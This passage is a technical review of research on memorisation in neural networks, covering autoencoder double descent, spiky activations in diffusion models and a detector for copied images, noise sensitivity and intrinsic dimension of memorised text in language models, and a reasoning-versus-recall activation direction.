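An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained autoencoders with 10,000 input numbers, called features, and only two hidden units. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so an input had about ten active features. The researchers scaled every input x to length 1. The hidden layer and the output are

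h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W holds the weights, which the network uses in both directions, and b is a list of constants.

With two hidden units, every input becomes a point on a plane. When the training set was small, the training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon, one per corner, while the features, plotted as the columns of W, were scattered with no clear shape. With many thousands of examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

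Placing the training examples at the corners of a polygon lets the network recover them. Suppose five examples with no active features in common sit at the corners of a pentagon, 1.2 from the centre. Taking the dot product of one example's point with each of the five points gives a score of 1.45 for the example itself, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the other two. The constants in b can subtract 0.45 from every score, leaving 1 for the right example and 0 or less for the others. The ReLU then sets the negative scores to 0. With 30 examples, neighbouring corners are only 12 degrees apart, and the same method needs points 6.8 from the centre. In the trained networks, the points' distance from the centre peaked at about 30 examples.

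Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the hidden layer each training example has to itself with

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where hᵢ is the example's point, ĥᵢ is the same point scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples. D is 1 if no other example varies along the same direction, and 2/T if T examples form a regular polygon, so each corner of a pentagon gets 0.4. The same formula applied to the columns of W gives a value for each feature. In small training sets the examples had values of 2/T and the features had small ones. In large training sets, five features had large values and the examples had small ones.

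Between these two regimes, both pictures were messy and the test loss peaked. As the training set grew, the network therefore got worse before it got better, which is another case of double descent. In Henighan and colleagues' networks, the messy stage began at about 700 examples and the feature regime began at about 5,000. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the paper, found the same stages but put these points at about 100 and 20,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, who also replicated the work, found similar shapes with a tenth as many features, and double descent with other loss functions.

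Jermyn then tested what determines when features replace training examples in the hidden layer. Changing the weight decay did not move the transition, but changing how often each feature was active did. The networks learned features once each one had appeared roughly ten times, which at the original probability of 0.001 means about 10,000 examples. He also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. That example replaced one of the five features in the hidden layer, so even this tiny network memorised and generalised at once.

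I think the polygon of examples resembles the neural collapse seen in classifiers, with every example as its own class, since the points are equally far from the origin and spread as far apart as two dimensions allow. As with stripes and blocks, the picture can mislead because it depends on what one plots. In the large-data networks, the training examples also traced out a pentagon, because most inputs activated at most one of the five main features. A tidy arrangement of examples is therefore not enough to show memorisation, and one has to plot the features as well.

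### Spiky and balanced activations

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. In training, it receives noisy copies of images and learns to predict the originals. For a finite training set, a formula gives the best possible prediction for a noisy image y:

f(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where the xᵢ are the training images, σ is the amount of noise and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the training set has two images of a single pixel, with values 0 and 1, and σ is 0.2. For a noisy value of 0.3, the first image gets 99.3% of the weight and the prediction is 0.007. Repeating such steps leads back to a training image, so a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only copy. A classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still generalise, but a diffusion model has to miss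 its optimum to produce anything new.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied a small denoising autoencoder with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They proved that if it has at least as many units as training images, and the images point in sufficiently different directions, one solution stores each image in the weights of its own unit. A noisy copy of an image then activates almost only that unit, which they call a spiky representation. If there are far more images than units and the images fall into groups, another solution gives each group several units that capture its main directions of variation. An image then activates several units, which they call a balanced representation.

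The theorems show that these solutions are local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the training loss, but not that training finds them. The researchers therefore also trained such networks on photographs of faces. With five faces, chosen to be clearly different, the weights looked like those faces. With 10,000, the weights captured general statistics of faces, and the network could produce new faces. The same training image produced a few very large activations in the first network and more even ones in the second. The two networks also differed in learning rate, weight decay and number of updates, though the researchers report that the contrast remained clear after modest changes to these settings.

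In the small networks trained on faces, spiky activations were a sign that a network had memorised its training set, but they could not be used to tell whether a particular face was in that set. The network trained on five faces also produced spiky representations for unseen faces, because each unseen face activated the units of the stored faces it resembled.

This is compatible with the finding by Collins and colleagues that memorising classifiers need more patterns to describe their activations, because that study counted patterns over a whole batch, while spikiness is measured on one image at a time. If five images each activate a different unit, the activations for each image are as simple as possible, but describing all five takes five patterns. Spikiness is closer to the finding by Maini and colleagues that removing a handful of units changed a classifier's answer for a mislabelled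 image, though removing units gives stronger evidence than observing a spike.

### A detector for copied images

Zhang, Li and colleagues turned the idea into a test of whether an image generated by a large diffusion model is memorised. They add a little noise to the image, run it through the model without a text prompt, and record one layer's activations, keeping each unit's largest value over all positions. If the standard deviation of these values exceeds a threshold, the test classes the image as memorised.

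For four units, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) have a standard deviation of 1.73, while (2, 2, 2, 2), which have the same overall size, have a standard deviation of 0. But the standard deviation also grows with the size of the activations, so (6, 2, 6, 2) have a standard deviation of 2 even though they are less spiky than (4, 0, 0, 0). The researchers found that other measures, including one that ignores overall size, separated the images about as well, so size alone probably doesn't explain the results.

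They tested the detector on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates images from text, and on two other models, DiT and EDM. The table compares it with a method from *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024), which also needs no prompt but examines the model's output around an image instead of the model's hidden layers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen memorised image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. The other columns give the share of memorised images each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the new ones.

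| Model and training images | Detector, AUC | Detector, caught | Geometric method, AUC | Geometric method, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, LAION | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.956 | 91.5% |
| DiT, ImageNet | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971 | 52.8% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713 | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, an older method that needs the prompt did equally well, with an AUC of 0.986, but took twice as long.

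These figures come from tests on clear cases. For DiT and EDM, the researchers counted an image as memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and left out everything in between. For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts already known to produce copies or new images. The test sets also had equal numbers of memorised and new images. If only one image in 1,000 were a copy, the Stable Diffusion detector would catch 96 of the 100 copies among 100,000 images and wrongly flag 999 other images.

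The two groups of images may also differ in content. Running the same images through a second model trained without them would show whether the spikes come from memorisation or from the images' content. The five-face and 10,000-face autoencoders come close to this comparison, but for the large models, the only comparison is between examples in the same model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also changed the activations while Stable Diffusion was generating images. They averaged the activations for 100 images in one style and added this average, at increasing strength, to the activations for another image. New images took on the style gradually, while memorised ones barely changed at first and then changed abruptly. The evidence for this difference is a set of example pictures, not a measured rate.

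### Recited and unrecited text

Researchers usually test a language model for memorisation by giving it the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, did this for 20 models from six families with known training data, including Pythia, OLMo and the code model StarCoder. They gave each model 32 tokens and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced all of the next 32, and as unmemorised if it got none right.

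The researchers added random noise to the output of the first layer, with a standard deviation of 10% to 50% of the activations' typical size. They then measured how similar the following layers' activations were with and without the noise. The noise disrupted the early layers most. Similarity generally recovered in later layers, as if the model were filtering the noise out, but it recovered less for memorised passages.

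Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found that classifiers that memorise are more sensitive to noise than classifiers that learn. Chen and colleagues' result is the closest parallel in language models, but they compared the similarity of activations for passages within one network, while Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared the accuracy of whole networks.

The passages also differed in several other ways, any of which could affect how well later layers recover from noise. Unmemorised passages tended to have rarer tokens. Code, mathematics and other strictly structured text made up 75% of what the one-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised, and 45% of what a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had. A passage on which a model gets all 32 tokens wrong is unusually hard to predict, as well as unmemorised. To isolate the effect of memorisation, one could train a second model without the recited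 passages and give both models the same text, as Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues did with images.

Chen and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A small set of heads mattered for reciting most kinds of text. These heads were distributed similarly across the layers within a model family but differently between families, so there is no standard depth at which language models recite.

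### The dimension of a passage

In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) asked whether language models memorise geometrically simple passages more easily. He tested GPT-Neo models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters on 150-token passages from their training data. He grouped the passages by how many exact copies the training data contained.

Each token in a passage has its own activations, so a passage is a cloud of points, and Arnold estimated its intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, the nearest-neighbour method described earlier. The dimension was 2.08 for a standard privacy notice and 9.07 for a description of a lakeside town. Among passages with fewer than ten copies, models of every size reproduced low-dimensional passages more often. With 10 to 100 copies, the trend was weaker in the large models and slightly reversed in the small ones.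 Above 100 copies, dimension made almost no difference.

Ansuini and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in the layers of the classifiers they were studying. Arnold studied GPT-Neo but calculated intrinsic dimension from the activations of BERT, a different language model, so his measurement describes the passage and can't show how GPT-Neo represents memorised text. His controls for length and exact copies are valuable, but he notes that they don't cover near-copies. This matters because a privacy notice probably appears on many websites with a few words changed, and GPT-Neo may recite it for that reason.

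### Reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared reasoning questions with memory questions in four model families with seven to nine billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the memory questions included factual ones from PopQA. For MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects, they asked the language model GPT-4o to score how much reasoning each question needed, then split the set at a score of 0.5.

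For each layer, subtracting the memory group's average activation at the last token of the question from the reasoning group's average gives a direction. Each question's position along that direction is a single number. In the middle layers, this number separated the two groups across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Its rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.840 in one model and 0.752 in another.

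Moving the activations along the direction also changed the answers. Pushing Gemma 2's activations towards reasoning raised its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral's accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Pushing towards memory improved performance on memory questions. The experimenters had to know each question's type to choose which way to push, and they tuned the strength of the push on separate questions.

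In one experiment, they took 184 questions that LLaMA 3 had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the wrong side for their type. Moving the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. This result is less convincing than it looks because every answer was wrong to begin with, so accuracy could not have fallen. Moving the activations by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the gain was specific to the direction they chose.

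Most of this concerns the type of question, not memorisation in the sense used for classifiers. A model can learn the capital of a country from thousands of different sentences without being able to recite any of them. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues came closer to testing memorisation in that sense by comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in 100 of its problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt accuracy more on the changed problems than on the originals, which suggests that the models had seen the originals in training. However, the researchers inferred this from the accuracies alone, and the changed problems may simply be harder. OLMo 2's training data is public, so one could search it for the originals.

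The vocabulary of the questions may explain much of the separation. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, first compared mathematics problems with PopQA questions and found that length alone sorted them with 96.5% accuracy. He then drew 400 questions from four datasets, with similar lengths in the two groups, and tested Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. A single direction in the model's activations sorted these questions with 99.75% accuracy (one mistake). A classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 96% (16 mistakes). Hong and colleagues' results across languages are evidence against an explanation based on vocabulary alone, but near-perfect separation is weak evidence when a classifier that sees only the words does almost as well.

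The direction also changed with further training. Nabi compared the model with a publicly available version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A new direction fitted to that version still separated the questions perfectly, but it was on average about 63 degrees from the original. Anyone using such a direction to monitor a model would have to refit it after each round of training.
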